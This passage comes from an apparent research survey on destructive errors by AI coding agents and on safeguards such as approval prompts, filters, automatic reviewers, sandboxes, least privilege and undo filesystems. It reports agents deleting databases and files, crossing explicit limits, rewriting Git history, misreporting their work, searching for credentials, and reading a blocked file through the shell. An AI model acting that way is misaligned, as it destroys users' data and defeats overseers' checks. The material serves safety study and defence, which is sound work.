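Benchmark transcripts avoid part of this problem because researchers collect them whether or not anything went wrong. Rahman and colleagues audited their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that had solved the task. Their main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65:

| Type of unsafe action | Number |
|---|---|
| Overwriting files | 19 |
| Deleting data | 17 |
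| Destroying a database | 13 |
| Controlling the system | 6 |
| Killing processes | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. If each came from a different run, 2.6% of the runs contained one of these actions. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

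In one solved run, an agent was building a software project when it got the message "No space left on device". It cleared the largest directory it could find and finished the build. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the agent destroyed weeks of computation. This was a planning mistake, because the agent wrongly assumed that the directory was expendable. The deletion of `/srv/tmp-render` was similar, but a directory's size is even weaker evidence than its name that nobody needs it.

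The human annotators had marked the step as correct in 54% of the unsafe actions, because they counted a step as an error only if it led away from a solution. Deleting an experiment to make room for a build could be marked correct because it leads towards a solution. Labels made to explain task failure therefore miss over half of these unsafe actions, so comparing the study's labelled mistakes with its safety audit would not show how likely each kind of error is to be destructive. Annotators would also have to mark steps that were wrong because of what they put at risk.

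In 97% of the unsafe actions, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. This is a useful warning sign only if agents acknowledge risk more often before harmless deletions, and the audit does not report how often they do.

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests task success and harm separately. The researchers started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks, each with a test of whether the agent's solution worked. A language model made a small change to the instructions, either leaving something unclear or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test for a particular unintended harm. If an agent passed the original test but also caused the harm, the modified task became a candidate. From 1,046 candidates, the researchers kept the 150 that two model judges rated highest.

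One task asks the agent to append `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and renumber the lines. The added instruction requires a script that someone can run again without appending the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying `file2.txt`, which the user had not asked it to change.

Four newer models that were not used to build the benchmark completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe success, at 45%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the lowest, at 27%. Chen and colleagues selected these tasks because they had already led an agent to cause harm, so ordinary work should be much safer. The tests also count all harm equally, even though the text of `file2.txt` survives in `file1.txt`, while other tasks involve deleted logs or exposed passwords.

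Human annotators judged 21 of 25 sampled benchmark tasks to be valid, so users might reasonably have wanted some of what was measured as harm. Even so, the results show that passing a task's own test is weak evidence that the agent damaged nothing else. They do not show which errors are most dangerous, because unclear instructions and extra discretion mainly lead to one kind of error, planning mistakes with the wrong scope or a false premise.

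### How often errors do damage

Ordinary coding sessions come closer to supplying the missing denominator. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, some run in a code editor and others from the command line. GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass kept 16,118 of them. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes that were kept and judged 93% to be genuine.

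An episode can take more than one form, and the last column is again an approximate match:

| Form of the episode | Share of episodes | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a developer's constraint | 38.3% | Violation or lapse |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Planning mistake |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Misread feedback, if the agent believed its report |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | None |
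| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Planning mistake or misread feedback |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Planning mistake |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | Execution slip or planning mistake |

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

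The study gives enough information to calculate the lift for one error, faulty code. The system was damaged in 25% of episodes with faulty code, compared with 8.5% of all episodes, a lift of about 2.9. Faulty code was involved in roughly half of all the damage, though it appeared in fewer than a fifth of episodes. But about three-quarters of the damage was to the code or the task, such as a program that no longer compiled. Faulty code causes this kind of damage almost by definition, and most of it is not what a user would fear from a shell agent.

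Damage that was hard to reverse had a different pattern. In most of the 11 episodes with such damage, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work. This may be only weak evidence that violations are the most dangerous errors, because 38% of all episodes involved a violated constraint, so about four of any 11 would do so by chance. "Most" could mean as few as six, and six or more would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence would be stronger if the number were nine or ten.

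Even the number 11 is uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. Tang and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, but that limit is almost 30 times 0.07%. The study also misses errors that developers never commented on, including harmless ones they ignored and destructive ones they had not yet discovered.

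Tang and colleagues have released their labels for all the episodes, so other researchers can calculate the damage rate for each form. To calculate the rate for slips or lapses, they would have to reread the sessions, because the label "violated a developer's constraint" covers both instructions the agent forgot and instructions it overrode.

Researchers can also obtain rates by recreating incidents and counting how often they happen again. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn public reports into 108 offline simulations of 96 incidents. Each simulation contains the hazard reported to have caused the incident, such as tests that use a live database, and nearly all have a control version without the hazard. Five models each went through every version three times, and a program checked the final state for harm.

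The next table covers the four main causes that did not require an attacker. The incident counts come from 72 events that caused real-world harm, while the simulations also include demonstrations and vendors' own tests.

| Cause of the original incident | Nearest category | Real-world incidents | Simulated runs that repeated the harm, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | Planning mistake or execution slip | 23 | 17–21% |
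| Took a high-impact action without the usual confirmation or limit | Planning mistake, or a latent condition | 21 | 29–44% |
| Went beyond its goal | Planning mistake or violation | 10 | 21–45% |
| Disregarded an explicit instruction | Violation or lapse | 7 | 0–30% |

Acting on the wrong target caused the most real-world incidents, but all five models repeated the harm less often in simulations of this error than in simulations of unconfirmed actions. Ranking the errors by number of incidents therefore gives a different order from ranking them by how often the models repeated the harm.

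These rates do not measure how dangerous each kind of error is. The cause describes the original agent's error, and a model in the simulation might avoid it or make a different one. All the simulations start from cases in which an agent had already done harm or someone had shown that it could, so the percentages show how often today's models cause harm in situations already known to be risky. The last row is particularly uncertain because it rests on only eight simulations, or about 24 runs per model.

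The 72 incidents include one clear lapse. An assistant called OpenClaw had been told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it shortened its context, and then deleted more than 200 emails. Lapses can therefore be destructive, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they are.

### Privilege, scope and reversibility

A rival hypothesis is that the kind of error matters little once it has occurred. Harm would then depend mainly on what the command was allowed to change (privilege), how much it affected (scope), and whether anyone could undo it (reversibility). The clean-up task gives this some support, since a lapse and a violation there led to the same command and the same lost logs.

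The invented errors from the start of this section can show how the hypothesis might be true even though slips appear four times as dangerous. Suppose that someone also records whether each command was capable of destroying data:

| Command | Planning mistakes | Destructive | Slips | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could destroy data | 120 | 12 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Could not destroy data | 480 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

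Among commands that could destroy data, the two kinds of error are equally dangerous. Slips looked worse only because 80% of them occurred in such commands, compared with 20% of planning mistakes. In real transcripts, the difference might shrink, disappear or grow when only these commands are compared. Knowing the kind of error would improve the prediction only if some difference remained.

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% of runs in the matched controls, which lacked the hazard. This difference is little evidence for the rival hypothesis that a hazard predicts harm better than an error does, because the researchers designed the controls so that even an agent instructed to be reckless could not cause the harm. The low rate in the controls therefore confirms that most of them work as intended.

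When the hazard was present, the models avoided the harm in at least two-thirds of runs. On 63 of the simulations, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. All six models had the same tools and faced the same hazards, so their decisions must have affected the outcome.

The simulation of the Replit incident supports the rival hypothesis in a different way. By its own account, the original agent knowingly changed the database during a freeze. In about half of the simulated runs, the agent instead fixed a bug and ran the project's tests, which erased the live records because the tests and the live site shared a database. Running tests after a fix is normal practice, so the error was probably a false premise about what the tests would touch, not a violation. Either error could destroy the same records, and both depended on the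 shared database.

Evidence about scope is harder to interpret. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%). This would suggest that working outside the project is riskier if agents rarely do it, but not if they do it 40% of the time.

Tang and colleagues found that damage from command-line agents spread further than damage from agents in code editors. It affected shared parts of the project, such as a live website or a Git branch, in 31% of damaging command-line episodes, compared with 13% of those in editors, and external services in 8%, compared with 2%. But command-line episodes were slightly less likely to cause damage (7.7% compared with 9.0%), so wider reach may make damage more serious without making it more frequent. The two groups also differed in their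 agents and tasks, and command-line agents violated more constraints, so reach may not be the only reason for the difference.

The Agent Incident Registry might appear to settle the matter, because the share of records with real harm rises with the agent's independence:

| Independence of the agent | Records with real harm | Among failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 4 of 4 |
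| Needs approval for important actions | 8% | 1 of 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 16 of 17 |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 13 of 16 |

The increase disappears among failures without an attacker. Most records about assistants concern vulnerabilities reported before they did any known harm, which makes assistants look safer. The registry also can't be used to separate independence from privilege, because it has no information on tool access for any of its 487 records and too little on authority or reversibility to compare records on either.

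Privilege, scope and reversibility have a clear advantage as predictors because a harness can often assess them before a command runs, by checking which files the agent is allowed to delete and whether a backup exists. A slip can usually be identified only afterwards, by comparing the command with the agent's reasoning. Reversibility also helps predict permanent loss, but partly by definition, since permanent loss requires an action that cannot be undone.

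For these reasons, the rival hypothesis is probably right about which errors lead to serious losses. The kind of error still matters, because preventing the next one requires knowing whether the agent forgot an instruction, overrode it or acted on a false belief. Nobody has yet compared the two sets of predictors on the same transcripts.

Researchers could start with existing data. Zhao and colleagues' labels for the causes of failure and Rahman and colleagues' safety audit both cover transcripts from the *CodeTracer* project, so researchers could look for runs that appear in both studies and combine the results. They would then have to add the errors in successful runs and record what each command could reach and whether its effects could be undone.

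The main obstacle would be collecting enough transcripts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between destructive side-effect rates of 2% and 8%, a study needs about 200 errors of each kind. If the true rates were 0.5% and 2%, it would need about 860 of each, and even more to compare only commands with similar privileges. Rahman and colleagues' 65 unsafe actions would be too few to divide reliably among five kinds of error and several levels of privilege.

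## Safeguards before a command runs

Companies that run large computer systems use many safeguards to stop an operator's error before it does harm. Some give people another chance to notice the error, while others restrict what a command can do whether or not anyone notices. The first kind depends on assumptions about the operator, several of which do not hold for an agent.

Agents already work under some of these safeguards, often with poor results. Zhong and colleagues found that the harness contributed to 218 of their 290 reports of filesystem misuse, and that the user's handling of approval requests contributed to 105. These counts overlap because a report can have more than one contributing factor.

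| Weakness | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project |
| The user approved everything in advance | 80 | A user chose YOLO mode to avoid hundreds of prompts |
| Rules for built-in tools did not cover the shell | 77 | The harness refused to open a file, so the agent read it with a shell command |
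| A filter checked the command's text but not its effect | 52 | A filter blocked one way of deleting files and allowed others |
| The sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, did not fit the work | 41 | A sandbox stopped a project's tests from running |
| The approval request was uninformative | 31 | A request to run `python3 setup.py` did not show what the script would do |

### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

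The command `rm -i` prompts the operator to confirm each deletion. An operator who typed the wrong name can catch the slip if they stop to read the prompt. An agent can answer the prompt itself, and it has little reason to doubt a command it has just written. Harnesses therefore prompt the user, but the user did not write the command and may not know what it is for.

Users also see so many permission requests that they start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the approved commands were probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users had stopped reading the requests.

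Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users may be more careful, because the testers had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative to manual approval. Fatigue would produce such a decline, and neither of these points explains it.

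Even an alert user can't find a planning mistake by reading only the command. In the clean-up task, the prompt would show `xargs rm < old.txt`, which is what the agent meant to run, but not that the list includes `billing.log` or that a database needs that file. A user who knows the shell can see a slip such as a stray `~/`. The user may also notice a lapse or a violation if they remember the instruction that the agent is about to break.

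A more useful request would list the files affected, whether anyone could restore them, and why the agent thinks they are expendable. Users seem to look harder when judging a plan. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections may only be requests for changes.

### A second person's approval

A colleague who reviews a change may know something that its author does not, so a second person's approval can stop planning mistakes as well as slips. It also makes violations harder, because nobody can act alone. The safeguard depends on the reviewer having time and thinking independently. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a guide to automated software delivery, warns that deadline pressure can turn approval into rubber-stamping. Reviewers can also miss part of a change, as Atlassian's did when they checked the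 deletion script but not the identifiers it would receive.

For agents, the second reviewer is increasingly another model. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined who has to take part in each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. In Codex's two approval modes, the agent could achieve 53% of the possible outcomes alone and needed a reviewer for the rest. The reviewer was the user in one mode and another model in the other. In Full Access mode, the agent could achieve all the possible outcomes alone.

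This analysis shows where a reviewer takes part, but not how well the reviewer judges. A model reviewer does not get tired, and if it has no task of its own, it has less reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle. Its independence from the agent is doubtful, though, because models with similar training may share false beliefs.

### Filters

A filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns and allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. It can catch slips with a recognisable form, such as an unquoted `~` after `rm -r`. But it can miss other commands that have the same effect, and a command's effect can depend on where it runs. For example, `make clean` normally removes files that the computer can rebuild, but it runs whatever the project's Makefile specifies.

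*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker called CARE, which applies fixed rules and refers doubtful commands to a model. The tests used SABER, a set of 682 shell tasks in which an agent can easily cause a particular harm. CARE reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 15.0%. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. CARE made almost no difference in these tasks; 69.6% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval step.

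Users weaken filters further by writing rules that approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users have written such a rule. It found that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has practically the same effect.

### Automatic approval

Coding agents now often leave the approval of commands to a separate model. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and it is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick check first flags suspicious commands, and the model then reasons about those. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning, which might sway the model toward a bad decision, and the output of earlier commands, which might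 contain an attacker's instructions.

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which examines only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files inside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

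A cheaper approach uses decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 of them on synthetic tool calls, using rules that covered, for example, the permanent deletion of data. With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised detection to 98.2% and cut the interruptions to 4.8%. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases, and Beno develops a product that uses decision models. In the main test, the models received only the proposed action, so they could judge whether it would delete data but not whether the user wanted the data deleted.

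Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, got much worse results. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks with unclear limits, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

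| Checker | Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions approved | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, August 2026: clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Jev 1.14 with examples | Beno: synthetic hazards | 1.8% | 4.8% |
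| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues: unclear limits | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues: unclear limits | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues: unclear limits | 80% | 31% |

The difference lies mainly in what the checker needed to know. A checker can recognise a clearly dangerous command without further information, but in Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output. No checker could have known these rules, though it could have asked the user. Stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 approved fewer unauthorised actions, but only because it refused to give a verdict on many actions, which Claude Code treats as a block.

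Automatic approval therefore has much the same weakness as a human reading a prompt. It catches commands that look wrong but often misses planning mistakes in which a normal command has the wrong target. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, in which the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

A checker with low error rates can still make many errors. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's March error rates, a checker that screens 100,000 commands would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually try another way, but the other 17 dangerous commands would run. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

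### Stating the limits

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and software component the agent could touch. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action. Qu and colleagues found a similar result when they stated what the user had consented to.

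Stating the limits mainly addresses planning mistakes with the wrong scope. It depends on the user knowing the limits and remembering to write them down, whereas Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. Some errors remained because the checker could not tell what a command would affect. For example, a command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number. Checkers that knew the limits approved 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they could not see earlier output showing who owned the job, and 4% when they could. Withholding output from a checker protects it from attackers, but makes this kind of planning mistake harder to catch.

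### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `rsync --delete --dry-run` lists the files the real command would delete, so an operator who has misunderstood `--delete` can notice the mistake before deleting anything. Dry runs can catch slips and planning mistakes if the operator reads the output correctly and the real command does the same thing.

An agent can easily do a dry run, but it may still not notice that its command rests on a false belief. If it thinks `billing.log` is a build log, it will see the name in the dry run's list of affected files and find nothing wrong, so someone else may have to judge the result.

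Wu and colleagues tested this idea with a system called Caper. Caper saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives a separate model a summary of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason. When a database update also deleted three tables, the summary showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the update.

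Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden harm, compared with 62.7% for Claude Code's auto mode. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these twins. Without the summary, the same reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the harmful tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the improvement came from better information, not greater strictness.

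These tasks favour a system that observes effects, because the harm wasn't visible in the command. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for auto mode. Caper also can't rehearse effects on other computers, because it disconnects the workspace from the network. It would have detected the PocketOS agent's attempt to contact Railway, but not the loss of the database.

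### Checklists

Pilots and surgeons use checklists mainly to prevent lapses. A checklist depends on people knowing how to do each step and ticking it only after doing it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a file of standing rules. Zhong and colleagues' 56 reports of unfollowed instructions show how unreliable such a file can be. An agent can also report a check it never made.

A harness can make the check compulsory. In the clean-up task, it could refuse to delete the release 4.2 logs until `diff -r` had found no difference between the originals and the copies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for listing which safeguards are mechanical and which depend on attention, and for testing whether they stop an action. It describes a safeguard that let everything through when a program it needed was missing.

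### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an account or token should have only the access its task requires. This limits the damage from all kinds of error, including violations, but does not prevent them. It relies on someone predicting what access the task needs, and on the operator not looking for more. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token by looking in an unrelated file. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which an agent began searching for other tokens after a login error. Powerful tokens therefore need to be stored where the agent cannot read them.

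Restrictions also have to cover the shell. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but still lets the agent use the shell, so it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduces the number from 552 to 76. An agent restricted this tightly can do little shell work, and the reports of ill-fitting sandboxes show that users often respond by turning the restriction off.

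### Separating production from test

If test and live systems are separate, an operator who makes a mistake during testing can destroy only test data. This protects against slips in choosing a target and against false beliefs about the environment, provided the boundary is real and nobody carries live credentials across it. Separation protects an agent as it does a person, but an agent may be worse at noticing when the separation is incomplete. A person might recognise a customer's name in a supposedly empty test database, whereas an agent may see the database only as an address in a settings file.

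In Wang and colleagues' simulations, removing a hazard such as a shared database almost eliminated the harm, as the researchers had intended. The boundary failed in the PocketOS deletion because a token gave access to the whole account, and in the Codex deletion because a setting was wrong.

### Limits on one command

A limit on how much one command may change, like AWS's restriction on removing servers, can stop both slips and planning mistakes. It depends on harmful actions being larger than normal ones, and on operators not splitting a large action into small ones. An agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session, so a limit for the whole session would be safer than one for each command.

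A limit of 1,000 files would have stopped the script that deleted 48,000 live files within a few seconds. But the old mirror alone contained 7,332 of the files the script deleted, so the developer would have expected the script to exceed the limit and might have approved the rest. A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted a single volume. The service would have needed a rule about the value of the volume's contents.

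### Training the model

Human operations have no direct counterpart to training, which can correct a tendency in every copy of a model. Developers report their tests of each model in a system card, and some of these tests measure destructive actions.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two early comparisons. In one test inside Claude Code, where testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18–25%. In another test, the failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

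Later models have not improved steadily. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview and still sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Such analysis could help identify violations when the model's written reasoning does not mention the rule.

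In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the newer model was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss.

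Even if an agent completes 100 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Later that September, OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). In its November announcement of GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. A new version can lose an earlier one's improvements, so developers have to repeat these tests for each release.

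The table matches each safeguard with the errors it addresses. Few of the tests distinguish slips from lapses or violations, so many of the matches are supported only by argument.

| Safeguard | Measured for agents | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that shows only the command | Clearly dangerous commands of any kind (testers caught 13.6%) | Slips; lapses and violations that the user recognises |
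| Second person's approval | None | Slips, planning mistakes and violations |
| Filter | Harmful commands of any kind (small reduction) | Slips with a recognisable form |
| Automatic approval | Clearly dangerous commands (caught 89%); planning mistakes with the wrong scope (mostly missed) | Slips and violations |
| Stated limits | Planning mistakes with the wrong scope; misjudged authority | Lapses, if the harness repeats the limits |
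| Dry run with a separate reviewer | False premises about what a tool does | Slips; missing knowledge of a command |
| Checklist | None | Lapses; planning mistakes due to a skipped check |
| Least privilege | What an agent can reach, but not how much harm this prevents | Damage from every kind of error |
| Separate test system | Harm from a shared system, in simulations designed to be safe without it | Slips in choosing a target; false premises about the environment |
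| Limit on one command | None | Large slips and planning mistakes |
| Training | Actions beyond the authorised scope; destructive actions of any kind | Each kind of error separately |

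## Detection, undo and learning after a command runs

Some errors will get past every safeguard that acts before a command runs, which is the argument for making commands reversible. Recovery doesn't depend on the kind of error, so restoring a deleted folder takes the same steps whether the agent slipped, guessed wrongly or ignored an instruction. But somebody has to notice the damage while a copy still exists, and agents often carry on unaware of what they have destroyed.

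### Undo for operators

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) proposed an undo function for the people who run servers. Patterson had worked on the study of failures at three internet services, so he had good reason to expect more operator errors.

Brown and Patterson's tool works in three stages: rewind, repair and replay. While the service is running, the tool logs each user's requests before they reach the system. When an operator discovers an error, the tool rewinds all the stored data to a point before it happened. The operator fixes the problem, and the tool then replays the logged requests into the repaired system so that users keep the work they did after that point. Brown and Patterson built a prototype for e-mail, which slowed the service only slightly and could fit days or weeks of the log on one disk.

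Replay can recover work that restoring a backup alone would lose. In 2017, GitLab restored a six-hour-old snapshot and lost everything users had added to the database since it was taken. If GitLab had kept a log of users' requests, replaying it might have recovered much of that data.

Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. If an operator repairs a broken spam filter and replays the mail, a message that someone read yesterday may disappear from their inbox. Brown and Patterson's tool therefore tracks such inconsistencies and compensates for them.

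### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built an undo function for agents. YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the computer's ordinary filesystem. In the clean-up task, it would work like this:

1. The harness runs each command inside YoloFS. The command sees the whole disk but has no other way to reach it.
2. When `rm` deletes a log, YoloFS marks the path as empty in a map that it keeps in memory, and leaves the real file alone. When a command writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. Later commands see the changed version.
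3. YoloFS records these changes in a journal. After each command it adds a marker, which serves as a snapshot.
4. The agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. `rm` still prints nothing, but the agent can now see which logs it removed.
5. If something looks wrong, the agent can "travel" to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the map for that moment from the journal. It also keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was the mistake.
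6. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real disk, aborts the session or decides later. The agent cannot commit or abort.

The snapshots add little overhead because ordinary file operations use only the current map and never search the history. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS performed as well as the ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

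The clean-up task doesn't suit this approach well, because the old logs stay on the real disk until the user commits. Deleting them therefore frees no space during the session. An agent that ran `df` would probably still see 97% of the disk in use, and might look for more files to delete. The user would at least see the extra deletions before they took effect.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

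To test whether agents would use the list of changes, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy code layout also deletes documentation. In some tasks the agent could read the script responsible, but in three tasks the damage came from a compiled program without its source code. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage.

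They also tested the systems on 112 routine operations, such as copying a folder or deleting a file. In the table, an interruption is any point where the agent needed a response from the user.

| System | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Interruptions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; changes awaited the user's review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
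| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex interrupted users as rarely as YoloFS did. But its approval requests in the damaging tasks showed only the command, which looked harmless, so a user could easily have approved it.

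After the command ran in the layout program task, Claude saw two rewritten source files and two deleted documents. It restored the previous snapshot and only then read the script closely, calling it destructive. It had found no reason to read it that closely before the command ran.

In the three cases where Claude failed to correct itself, it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. When a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, Claude noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. It also accepted an installer that overwrote the project's settings and a repair tool that reset two configuration files. A more detailed list would not have helped. The same would probably happen with `billing.log`, because an agent that thinks it is a build log expects to see its name among the deletions.

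The user could still have rejected these changes, but the evaluation did not test whether real users would, because a program answered the permission requests. One review at the end of a session may get more attention than hundreds of approval prompts, but a user in a hurry can still approve it without checking it carefully. A missing file is also easy to notice in the test projects, which contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, while a large build can change thousands of files.

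### What undo cannot reach

Once an agent or an attacker has read a password, nothing can undo that, so Zhong and colleagues have YoloFS control some accesses in advance. For each path, the user can allow all access, allow only reading, forbid all access, or have YoloFS ask first, either before any access or only before changes. By default, YoloFS asks before a command reads from the user's home directory. Its prompt names the file, such as the user's private login key, whereas an ordinary approval prompt might show only a harmless-looking build command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

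YoloFS also cannot undo calls to outside services. It could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, because the database was on Railway's computers. It might have kept the agent from reading the token, but only if the file containing it was outside the project or Crane had restricted it, since the agent can normally work inside the project without asking.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could also show the effects of an action, make them reversible, and ask before doing anything irreversible. Railway's 48-hour recovery period is a simple version of undo. After an e-mail or payment is sent, people can usually only compensate for it with a correction or a refund.

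### Backups the agent cannot delete

YoloFS stops protecting a file once the user commits its deletion. If nobody notices the loss for a month, only a backup can restore the file, and only if the same error didn't destroy the backup too. PocketOS's recent backups were deleted along with the volume they backed up.

Many programmers rely on Git instead, but Zhong and colleagues point out several gaps. Git tracks only selected files in one project, and users often exclude large files and secrets. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete. The script that deleted 48,000 files also damaged the local Git history. A mirror that copies every change is no safer because it copies deletions too.

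A backup is separate only if the agent cannot use its account or tokens to delete or overwrite it. A second disk in the same computer is not a separate backup if the agent can write to it.

Storing a backup separately does not help if the backup is empty or unreadable. GitLab discovered during its outage that its daily backups had been failing. A scheduled backup job, like a `cp` that prints nothing, is weak evidence of a usable copy because it shows only what somebody intended. A proper test restores the backup on another machine and compares the result with the original. The test also shows how long a restore takes, which Atlassian learned only when it had hundreds of sites to rebuild.

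### Watching a run as it happens

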